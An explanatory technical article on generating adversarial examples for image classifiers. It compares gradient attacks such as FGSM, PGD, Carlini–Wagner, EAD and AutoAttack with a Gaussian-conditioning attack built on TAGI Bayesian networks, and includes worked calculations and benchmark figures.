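# Generating adversarial examples by Gaussian inference instead of gradient descent: how it works, how well it attacks and what it costs

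## What adversarial examples are and what it means to infer one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Researchers usually find the alteration by optimisation. They compute how the network's error responds to each pixel, then change the pixels in the direction that increases the error. Nguyen and Goulet (2022) proposed another method in *Analytically Tractable Hidden-States Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They treat the image as uncertain and a false label as if it had been observed, then use a standard formula from probability theory to infer what the image would have to be. The method is of interest if it does something optimisation does not, or does the same thing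 more reliably or with less computation.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and altered them until it labelled every one "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average change per pixel, over 64 images, was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The researchers had to magnify the difference tenfold to make it visible in print.

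Whether an alteration fools a network depends on which pixels change and in which direction, not just on its size. On one small classifier of handwritten digits, adversarial alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every image, whereas random noise of 0.1 per pixel made it misclassify none. An attack is a method for finding the pixel changes that cause errors.

### What a classifier computes

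An image enters a network as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a grey image and three for each pixel of a colour image. Research on attacks often uses two collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes at 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image.

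The network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The last layer produces one score per class. In the usual design, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can be read as probabilities. The class with the largest number is the label. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. The attacks discussed here happen after training and change only the image, not the weights.

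### The attacker's knowledge and goal

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's structure and weights and can compute anything from them that the owner could. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst-case adversary. Nguyen and Goulet's attack and the gradient attacks they compare it with are all white-box.

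A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong label, while a non-targeted attack accepts any wrong label. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) illustrates targeting with three altered copies of one ostrich photograph, which the classifier Inception-v3 labelled "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum". The non-targeted goal is easier, since any image that achieves the targeted goal also achieves the non-targeted one. Carlini and Wagner also point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, a non-targeted attack does not need to change the other 20% of images, because they are already mislabelled.

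### How large is a small change?

The difference between the altered image and the original is the perturbation, and its size is the distortion. To express that size as one number, researchers use a norm. For a perturbation v with n entries, the general formula is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this gives the L1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes. With p = 2 it gives the L2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. As p grows without limit, the largest single change comes to dominate the sum, and the L-infinity norm is simply that largest change. The three can rank the same perturbations very differently, as two alterations of an MNIST image show:

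| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.01 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The two alterations are equally large in the L2 norm, but the second is 28 times larger in L1 and 28 times smaller in L-infinity. An attack that keeps L1 low therefore tends to concentrate its changes on few pixels, while a limit on L-infinity allows changes to every pixel as long as each is small. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best and note that none matches human perception perfectly.

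Unless qualified, "distortion" means L2 distortion, which Szegedy and colleagues set out to minimise. Their per-pixel figures are L2 distances divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For MNIST that divisor is 28, so the average of 0.058 on the digit classifier corresponds to an L2 distortion of about 1.6.

### The gradient with respect to the input

A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits a given label, so it is low when the network assigns that label a high probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel alone gets brighter. An attacker computes this gradient with the weights held fixed, whereas training holds the images fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the weights. Backpropagation computes all 784 or 3,072 entries of the input gradient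 in a single pass backwards through the layers from the output. Taking derivatives of each class score separately, instead of one overall loss, gives a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each score and a column for each pixel.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a short calculation to show why such tiny changes can have large effects. It considers a single unit that multiplies n pixels by n weights and adds up the products, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is the list of weights. If every pixel shifts by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, every shift increases the sum. The total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. With illustrative values of ε = 0.01 and m = 0.5, the sum grows by 3.9 for an MNIST image and 15.4 for a CIFAR-10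 image, although no pixel moves by more than 0.01. Random noise changes the sum much less, because its ups and downs are unrelated to the signs of the weights and cancel out on average.

The reasoning for a single sum also carries over well to real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel value of a panda photograph by 0.007, and the classifier GoogLeNet's label changed to "gibbon". For GoogLeNet, a shift of that size corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

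### Weights as distributions

Nguyen and Goulet use a Bayesian neural network, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of the single number used in an ordinary network. The distribution gives both a best estimate of the weight and the uncertainty in that estimate. If a weight of exactly 2 multiplies an input of 3, the product is 6. If the weight instead has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the product has mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. A Bayesian neural network therefore produces a spread along with each output, which is much of its appeal when data are scarce or the user needs to know how far to trust a prediction.

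*Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri, 2020) describes a network's weights and biases, its inputs and everything it computes on the way to its output by Gaussian distributions, bell curves that a mean and a variance determine completely. The paper assumes that an observed output y is the network's output plus a random error, whose standard deviation σ_V is called the observation noise. Its method, TAGI, trains the network without gradient descent by treating each training example as an observation and using it to update the distributions of the weights. A distribution is called the prior before such an update and the posterior after it.

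Nothing confines the update to weights. If the pixels have distributions too, an observation at the output can update the pixels.

### Conditioning a Gaussian

The update rests on a textbook result. Let X and Y be jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of the two also follows a bell curve, and let someone learn that Y has the value y. X is then still Gaussian, with

new mean of X = old mean of X + cov(X, Y) × [1 / var(Y)] × (y − mean of Y)

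new variance of X = old variance of X − cov(X, Y)² / var(Y)

Here cov(X, Y) is the covariance, a measure of how far the two quantities vary together. The last bracket in the formula for the mean is the residual, the gap between the observed value and the expected one. In words: the new mean is the old mean plus covariance times inverse variance of the observation times residual. With many pixels and several outputs, the means become vectors and the variances and covariances become matrices:

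μ(X|y) = μ(X) + Σ(XY) Σ(Y)⁻¹ [y − μ(Y)]

Σ(X|y) = Σ(X) − Σ(XY) Σ(Y)⁻¹ Σ(YX)

A one-pixel image and a one-weight network illustrate the formula. The pixel X has mean 0.5, its actual brightness, and standard deviation σ_X = 0.1, so its variance is 0.01. The network doubles its input, so the output has mean 1.0 and variance 2² × 0.01 = 0.04, and its covariance with the pixel is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. Observation noise with standard deviation σ_V = 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output variance, so var(Y) = 0.05.

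Now declare that the observed output is 1.5. The residual is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, and the two lines of the formula become

new mean = 0.5 + 0.02 × (1 / 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.7

new variance = 0.01 − 0.02² / 0.05 = 0.002

The pixel has moved from 0.5 to 0.7. Fed back into the network, the new value produces an output of 1.4, most of the way to the declared 1.5. How far the pixel moves depends on the two standard deviations:

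| σ_X | σ_V | New mean of the pixel | Output it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.750 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.700 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.534 | 1.07 |

With no observation noise, the pixel moves all the way to the value that yields 1.5. With more noise, the observation moves the pixel less. A small σ_X means near-certainty about the pixel's original value, so the pixel hardly moves.

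This arithmetic does not depend on the observation being true. The pixel would end up at 0.7 whether the value 1.5 was measured or made up. The new variance does not depend on y, so a false observation reduces the uncertainty as much as a true one.

The calculation in the example is exact because doubling is linear. A real network multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain inputs and passes the results through nonlinear functions. The results are then no longer exactly Gaussian, so TAGI has to approximate.

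### Inferring the image from the label

A classifier normally infers a label from an image. Nguyen and Goulet instead fix a false label and infer the image. They use the original pixels as the prior mean and the wrong label as the observation, and the posterior mean is the altered image. The procedure can be called a "conditioning attack", since conditioning means updating a distribution given an observation.

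An adversarial example can be obtained by optimisation, conditioning or sampling. Optimisation, which NIST describes as the common practice in the white-box setting, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label as desired. Nguyen and Goulet model the image as Gaussian, condition it on observing a false label, and take the resulting mean as the adversarial example. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) treats the example as a random sample from a distribution that favours images both close to the original and likely to receive the target label.

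## The case for gradient-based attacks

An attacker with white-box access can use backpropagation to compute exactly how each pixel value affects the loss. Backpropagation goes through the same layers as the forward computation and multiplies by the same weights, so it takes about as much computation. A forward and a backward computation together make up one pass. Without backpropagation, the attacker would have to run the network on the original image, then change one pixel value at a time and rerun the network after each change. This takes 785 forward computations for an MNIST image and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image.

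Gradient attacks also let the attacker control distortion directly, either by minimising it as part of the objective or by enforcing a limit on it at every step. The conditioning attack controls distortion only indirectly, through σ_X and σ_V.

### From a constraint to a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues stated the problem that most later attacks try to solve. For an image x and a target label t, find the perturbation r that

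minimises ‖r‖₂
subject to label(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

A gradient method cannot handle the first constraint directly, because the label stays constant as the pixels change and then jumps. The researchers therefore replaced it with a penalty. In Carlini and Wagner's restatement, the attack minimises

c · ‖r‖₂² + loss(x + r, t)

and keeps only the limits on the pixels. If c is too large, the perturbation stays small and the label does not change. If c is too small, the label changes but the distortion is larger than it need be. A line search tries different values of c and keeps the closest adversarial example. For each value, the minimisation uses L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients.

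This method would find the smallest possible distortion if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no false minima. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the method may find a larger one. Across six MNIST classifiers, the average distortion it found ranged from about 1.6 to 3.9.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides later attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks limit the distortion and try to maximize the loss within that limit. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest distortion that produces a wrong label.

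### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest fixed-budget attack takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues compute the gradient g of the loss for the correct label and set the perturbation to

η = ε · sign(g)

This extends their calculation for a single weighted sum to a whole network, with the gradient in place of the weights. As long as the loss is close to linear, no other perturbation with an L-infinity norm of at most ε raises it more. If the limit applies to the L2 norm instead, the best step points along the gradient itself:

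η = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The sign formula is exact for logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a logistic regression that distinguishes threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%. The formula is only approximate for deeper networks, but it is often good enough. At the same ε, a network with "maxout" units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

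The attacker has only ε to tune in a single-step attack. But the gradient at the original image describes only the image's immediate surroundings, which is a serious handicap when the attack has to reach one particular label. Chen and colleagues searched a fine grid of ε values for each image, and the L2 version still reached a chosen label for only 1% of photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. Researchers still use the single step as a quick test. For example, *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the sign version and two versions that rescale the gradient.

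### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, recomputes the gradient after each small step. Under an L2 limit ε, with step size α, original image x₀ and current image xₖ, a non-targeted version repeats three lines:

z = xₖ + α · gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₂

δ = (z − x₀) · min(1, ε / ‖z − x₀‖₂)

xₖ₊₁ = clip(x₀ + δ) to the range 0 to 1

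The first line takes a step of length α. The second is the projection, which shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if the step has made it longer than that. For example, if ε = 1.5, a perturbation of length 2.0 is multiplied by 0.75. The third line clips pixel values to the range 0 to 1. Clipping cannot make the perturbation longer than ε again, because the original pixels are already in that range and clipping only moves a pixel closer to its original value.

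When Chen and colleagues replaced a single L2 step with ten steps a tenth the size, recomputing the gradient before each one, the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet rose from 1% to 100%.

PGD needs a limit on the distortion, a step size, a number of steps and a loss function, and many implementations also start from random points near the image. It does not minimize the distortion, so an attacker who wants the smallest one has to rerun it with different limits.

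### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimum-norm problem and asked which penalty a gradient method handles best. Their L2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

where c now multiplies the misclassification term instead of the distortion. That term is

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the score of class i before the softmax function, often called a logit. Suppose the target class has a score of 2 and its strongest rival has a score of 5. Then f is 3, and the attack can reduce it by raising the target's score or lowering the rival's. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and then only the distortion matters. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's score exceeds the rival's by κ.

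The researchers compared this loss with six others on MNIST. It reached an average distortion of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Three losses built on softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of cases. Cross-entropy did worse because its gradient grows during the search, from an average of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image to 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, and the search no longer limits distortion. This loss uses the scores before softmax, which change almost linearly between the two images, so a single c works throughout.

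To keep pixels in range, the attack uses a change of variable:

x′ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w. The optimiser can therefore vary w freely, with no need for clipping. Avoiding clipping matters for optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because clipping the image changes the starting point of the next step without adjusting the momentum to match.

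A binary search sets the remaining constant, c, to the smallest value that still produces the target label. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but added distortion. In 70% of cases, the smallest working value gave a distortion within 5% of the best found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. The attacker must also choose the number of search rounds, the number of steps in each, the learning rate and κ. A common setting is nine rounds of 1,000 steps, or 9,000 passes for one image.

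Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, object that this loss depends on only two scores at a time and doesn't account for the perturbation's effect on the others. They use the full Jacobian to solve a linearised version of Szegedy and colleagues' problem. One step is enough in theory, but in practice their attack sometimes has to recompute the Jacobian and repeat. It still needs far fewer iterations than competing attacks.

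### EAD and sparse perturbations

EAD, the "elastic-net" attack of Chen and colleagues, keeps Carlini and Wagner's loss f and adds the L1 norm to the objective:

c · f(x′) + β · ‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

With β = 0 this is the Carlini–Wagner problem. A positive β favours perturbations that leave many pixels unchanged. The tanh substitution does not work well here. When the researchers tried it, raising β barely changed the result. The L1 norm has a kink at zero, and ordinary gradient steps seldom settle exactly there.

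EAD therefore splits each iteration in two. It first takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective, giving a provisional value z for each pixel. It then applies a shrinkage rule:

- if z is within β of the original pixel, restore the original value;
- if z is higher than that, subtract β, and cap the result at 1;
- if z is lower than that, add β, and raise the result to 0 if it is negative.

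With β = 0.001, pixel changes smaller than 0.001 disappear and larger ones shrink by 0.001. A pixel that moved from 0.5 to 0.5008 goes back to 0.5, while one that moved from 0.5 to 0.520 ends at 0.519.

Besides the settings of the Carlini–Wagner attack, EAD needs a value of β and a rule for choosing among the successful images it meets along the way. One rule takes the image with the least combined L1 and L2 penalty and the other the image with the least L1 distortion. Chen and colleagues ran all the attacks on 1,000 correctly classified images from each collection, with a randomly chosen target label. The distortions are averages over successful attacks:

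| Attack | MNIST success | L1 | L2 | CIFAR-10 success | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One L2 gradient step | 34.6% | 39.2 | 3.28 | 42.8% | 39.5 | 1.16 |
| Ten L2 gradient steps | 100% | 30.3 | 2.41 | 100% | 17.1 | 0.49 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 22.5 | 1.97 | 100% | 13.6 | 0.39 |
| EAD, combined rule | 100% | 17.4 | 2.00 | 100% | 8.2 | 0.50 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 100% | 14.1 | 2.21 | 100% | 6.1 | 0.61 |

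Ten steps were enough for complete success against these undefended networks. The more elaborate attacks produced less distortion, and which one produced the least depended on the norm. A high success rate on such networks is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a new attack is good.

### How gradient attacks fail

The clearest failure involved defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to attack. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed that most of this protection was an unintended effect of rounding. During training, the method divides the scores by a constant, typically 100, before applying softmax, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. The method omits the division when the network is in use, so softmax outputs almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest. The gradient is then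 so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and L-BFGS stops at its starting point.

The adversarial examples still existed. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the scores before softmax, succeeded on every image, with an average distortion on MNIST of 2.2, up from 1.76. L-BFGS also worked again with a better loss. The fast gradient sign method still failed even with the scores scaled back down, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

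A gradient can also be present but misleading. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in AttackBench has a defence that obscures its gradients. AttackBench scores attacks on a scale where 100% means the smallest distortion any tested attack found. Under the L2 norm, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), an attack that steps towards an estimate of the nearest decision boundary, scored 96.9% on an undefended network but 1.2% on the one with obscured gradients. It still changed the label of 98.2% of the images there, but only with very large perturbations. A version of PGD with an adaptive step size scored 96.8% on the undefended network and 95.8% on the one with obscured gradients.

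Step size is a less severe problem. Steps that are too long jump over adversarial examples near the original image, and steps that are too short use up the budget before they reach one. None of the top-ranked attacks in AttackBench has a fixed step size, and nearly all of them rescale the gradient so that its length does not determine how far the image moves. The choice of loss can matter even more. On ImageNet, two implementations of the same adaptive PGD scored 36.2% and 95.9% under the L2 norm. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the first used cross-entropy and the second used a loss based on differences between class scores.

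These failures make a network look more robust than it is. A low success rate can mean that the network resists perturbations or that the attack was badly set up, and the rate alone does not show which.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines attacks that fail for different reasons. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fixed sequence of four attacks with no parameters to set. RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust models, relies on AutoAttack.

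The first two attacks are versions of AutoPGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with long steps and checks its progress at set points. If the loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses a ratio: the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so it isn't affected by the inflated scores that defeated earlier attacks on distilled networks.

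The third attack is FAB. The last, Square, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so it can fool a network that resists the other three only because its gradients are useless.

### AttackBench: equal budgets

Researchers who propose a new attack usually choose the networks, settings and budgets for comparing it with older ones. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to make these comparisons fair. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, all in non-targeted mode. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient attack. A wrapper around the network counted the passes and returned zero gradients once the budget ran out. It also kept the closest adversarial example found within the budget,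 even if the attack itself would have returned a worse one.

To compare the two families, the researchers converted fixed-budget attacks into minimum-norm ones by searching for the smallest limit at which each attack worked. They then drew a curve for each attack showing the share of images the network still classified correctly at each level of distortion. A stronger attack brings the curve down sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. The score, called optimality, is

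optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve. A* is the area under a second curve, built from the smallest distortion that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. B is the network's accuracy on unaltered images times the distortion at which the second curve reaches zero. For example, if B = 0.9, A* = 0.3 and A = 0.36, the optimality is (0.9 − 0.36) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.6 = 90%.

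The leaders differ by norm. L0 here means the number of altered pixels:

| Norm | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Optimality | Leader on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | AutoPGD |
| L2 | DDN and AutoPGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| L-infinity | AutoPGD, targeted version | 97.6% | AutoPGD, targeted version |

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) uses the gradient only for the direction of a step and sets the size of the perturbation separately. The L2 form of the single-step method scored 37.9%. EAD came fifth under the L1 norm on both CIFAR-10 (70%) and ImageNet (90.7%).

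Scores for older attacks depend heavily on the implementation. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack scored between 95.5% and 96% in three libraries, 84.8% in a fourth and 65.3% in a fifth. L2 PGD ranged from 51.4% to 96.1%. The budget also disadvantages the Carlini–Wagner attack, because the researchers had to fit its whole search for c into a small fraction of the usual number of steps. Anyone who reports beating "PGD" or "Carlini–Wagner" therefore needs to state the implementation and the number of steps.

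No single attack reached 100% on average across the networks, so an attacker does best by combining several.

### Gradient attacks in 2026

Scionis and colleagues took up that idea. They argue that AutoAttack has three weaknesses as a measure of robustness: it tests a network at only one level of distortion, it doesn't show how close its result is to the worst case, and it doesn't let the user trade accuracy against computation. Their alternative combines several minimum-norm gradient attacks, including a version of AutoPGD that shrinks its distortion limit after each success and widens it after each failure. A selection procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly allocates computation where it improves optimality most. The researchers used 17 defended networks to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them.

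With 12,000 forward and backward computations per image, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality under the L2 norm on 12 of the 13 test networks. With a third as many computations, it still did so on 12. AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 computations per image on these networks at its standard L2 limit, with the most robust networks needing the most. At that limit, the combination reduced the networks' accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The largest gain was on an ImageNet network, which was 20.3% accurate under AutoAttack and 15.5% accurate under the combination. Under the L-infinity norm, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points at its standard limit.

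The margins are small because the established attacks are already close to the best anyone has found. These attacks can still fail against a robust network. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study classified 77.1% of images correctly under each attack when the L2 distortion was limited to 0.5. By contrast, the Carlini–Wagner attack made Chen and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network assign a chosen label to every image, with an average L2 distortion of only 0.39.

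An attacker who wants a distribution over perturbations instead of a single altered image does not necessarily have to give up gradients. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) covers attacks designed to fool networks other than the one used to make the example, many of which build on the fast gradient sign method. One of these, ANDA, uses the statistics of repeated gradient steps to approximate a posterior distribution over perturbations.

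The best-documented gap in gradient-based attacks is in testing networks whose gradients carry little information. Scionis and colleagues combined only white-box gradient attacks, and they acknowledge that such a set does not faithfully measure defences that hide their gradients or contain steps with no derivative.

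## How Gaussian inference runs through a neural network

To condition an image on a label, an attacker needs the mean and variance of the network's output, and the output's covariance with every pixel. In a full network, the exact distributions have no usable formula, so TAGI (Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri, 2021, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*) substitutes a Gaussian at each step. It computes means and variances forward from the input to the output, then carries the effect of an observation back towards the input.

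### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Each unit in a layer adds up products of weights and incoming values, plus a bias:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Suppose a weight w and an incoming value a are independent Gaussians with means μ_w and μ_a and standard deviations σ_w and σ_a. Their product has

mean = μ_w · μ_a

variance = σ_w² σ_a² + σ_w² μ_a² + σ_a² μ_w²

Both formulas are exact. If w and a are correlated, the mean gains the term cov(w, a) and the variance gains cov(w, a)² + 2 · cov(w, a) · μ_w · μ_a. A further formula gives the covariance between the product and any other Gaussian quantity c:

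cov(c, wa) = cov(c, w) · μ_a + cov(c, a) · μ_w

When c is the incoming value a, and a is independent of w, this covariance equals σ_a² · μ_w. The backward computation depends on such covariances.

TAGI keeps the exact mean and variance of the product of two Gaussians but treats the product as Gaussian. If both have mean zero, the product's true distribution has a sharp spike at zero and long tails. Goulet and colleagues concede that the approximation is crude for a single product, but a unit adds up many products, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian, 6 for the product of two standard Gaussians, and 0.06 for the sum of 100 such products, all independent.

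A small output layer with two incoming values shows the arithmetic:

| Quantity | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| a₂ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| w₁ | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| w₂ | −0.6 | 0.01 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The product w₁a₁ has mean 0.8 and variance 0.0004 + 0.01 + 0.0256 = 0.036. The product w₂a₂ has mean −0.3 and variance 0.0001 + 0.0025 + 0.0036 = 0.0062. Means add up, and so do the variances of independent terms, so the output z has

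mean = 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6

variance = 0.036 + 0.0062 + 0.01 = 0.0522

### Straightening the activation function

In a hidden layer, z next goes through an activation function f, such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A curved or kinked function of a Gaussian is not Gaussian. TAGI replaces f with its tangent at the mean of z:

a = f(μ_z) + f′(μ_z) · (z − μ_z)

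A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so with f replaced by its tangent at μ_z, a is Gaussian with mean f(μ_z) and variance f′(μ_z)² · var(z). The network as a whole is still non-linear, because each new input changes the means and therefore the tangents.

For ReLU, the tangent's slope is 1 if the mean of z is positive and 0 if it is negative. The approximation is poor when z is likely to be near 0, where ReLU has its kink. For example, if z has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, it is positive 31% of the time, and the exact ReLU output has mean 0.040 and standard deviation 0.083. The tangent gives 0 for both, so the unit appears certain to be off. Its covariance with the next layer is also 0, so no observation at the output can revise the estimate of the unit.

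Goulet and colleagues knew of this weakness and chose the tangent because it takes so little computation. The method in *Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning* (Wagner, Wu and Huber, 2021) is closely related to TAGI but uses the exact mean and variance of a Gaussian after ReLU.

### Sending an observation backwards

The backward computation starts at the output, where the observation noise adds to the variance: var(y) = var(z) + σ_V². Suppose the target in the small example is y = 1 and σ_V = 0.2. The residual is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and conditioning gives

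new mean of z = 0.6 + (0.0522 / 0.0922) × 0.4 = 0.826

new variance of z = 0.0522 − 0.0522² / 0.0922 = 0.0226

TAGI then uses the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, a procedure from 1965 for systems that change over time. For example, an engineer tracking an aircraft updates its estimated position with each new measurement. The smoother then works back from the last moment to the first, using later measurements to correct earlier estimates. TAGI works back through the network's layers in the same way.

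For a quantity q in one layer and the unit z it feeds in the next, the rule is

gain = cov(q, z) / var(z)

new mean of q = old mean of q + gain × (new mean of z − old mean of z)

new variance of q = old variance of q + gain² × (new variance of z − old variance of z)

The gain is the amount by which the best estimate of q changes when z changes by 1. With many units in each layer, the gains form a matrix, the covariance between the two layers times the inverse covariance of the later one. The same rule updates weights, biases and hidden units. In the example, the mean of z rose by 0.226 and its variance fell by 0.0296:

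| Quantity | Covariance with z | Gain | New mean | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.032 | 0.613 | 1.139 | 0.0289 |
| a₂ | −0.006 | −0.115 | 0.474 | 0.0096 |
| w₁ | 0.010 | 0.192 | 0.843 | 0.0089 |
| w₂ | 0.005 | 0.096 | −0.578 | 0.0097 |
| b | 0.010 | 0.192 | 0.143 | 0.0089 |

The value a₁ moves furthest because it was the most uncertain and has the largest weight. The value a₂ moves down because its weight is negative. Multiplying out the new means gives an output of 0.830, close to the update's target of 0.826.

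In this example, conditioning a₁ directly on y moves it by (0.032 / 0.0922) × 0.4 = 0.139, the same amount as going through z. The smoother applies the conditioning formula in stages, passing each stage's result to the layer before it.

When Goulet and colleagues trained TAGI on images, they set the variance of the pixels to zero. A quantity with no variance has no covariance with anything, so its gain is zero and the update doesn't change it. Training needs only the new weights and biases, and Nguyen and Goulet note that earlier work discarded the updated hidden units after each training step. Nguyen and Goulet's attack gives the pixels a nonzero variance and keeps their updated values.

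### Why the update goes layer by layer

In principle, one application of the conditioning formula could update every weight at once, but this requires the covariance of every parameter with every other. The network that Goulet and colleagues trained on MNIST has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 800 units and 11 outputs, for a total of 1,277,611 weights and biases. Their full covariance matrix would have about 1.6 trillion entries and take up 6.5 terabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing each symmetric pair once would halve that, but it would still be far too much for a small digit classifier.

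TAGI avoids the matrix with two simplifications. One is to use only diagonal covariance matrices for the parameters and for the units within a layer, so each weight and unit has a mean and a variance but no covariance with its neighbours. Inverting a layer's covariance matrix then only requires dividing by each variance, and the correction to a unit that feeds several others is the sum of the corrections from those units.

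The other simplification uses the structure of the network. Layer 1 affects layer 3 only through layer 2. If the parameters of different layers are also independent, then layers 1 and 3 are conditionally independent given layer 2, so knowing the exact values in layer 2 makes those in layer 1 uninformative about layer 3. Updating a layer therefore requires only the next layer, and no covariances between non-adjacent layers.

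With these simplifications, computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of weights. The older Kalman-filter methods that Goulet and colleagues review keep full covariance matrices, and their computation and storage grow with the square of the number of weights.

Dropping the covariances loses information. In 1992, David MacKay found diagonal approximations useless for networks with 5 to 20 hidden units per layer, because the weights were so strongly correlated after training. Goulet and colleagues argue that the problem fades as layers get wider. When they trained small networks with full covariances on 20 data points, large correlations appeared throughout the correlation matrix with 5 units per layer, but only in a small part of it with 50.

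A simple calculation shows why width helps. If we observe the exact sum of n independent standard Gaussians, any two of them then have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), because if one is higher, the rest must add up to less. The correlation is −0.25 for 5 variables and about −0.01 for 100. Goulet and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Farquhar and colleagues that found no significant difference in performance between diagonal and full covariances for the weights of deep networks.

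### Labels as paths through a tree

Classifiers usually end in a softmax function, which has no closed-form result when its inputs are Gaussian. TAGI instead places the classes at the ends of a binary tree. Each branching point has its own output unit, and the first branch is taken if that unit's value is positive, the second if it is negative.

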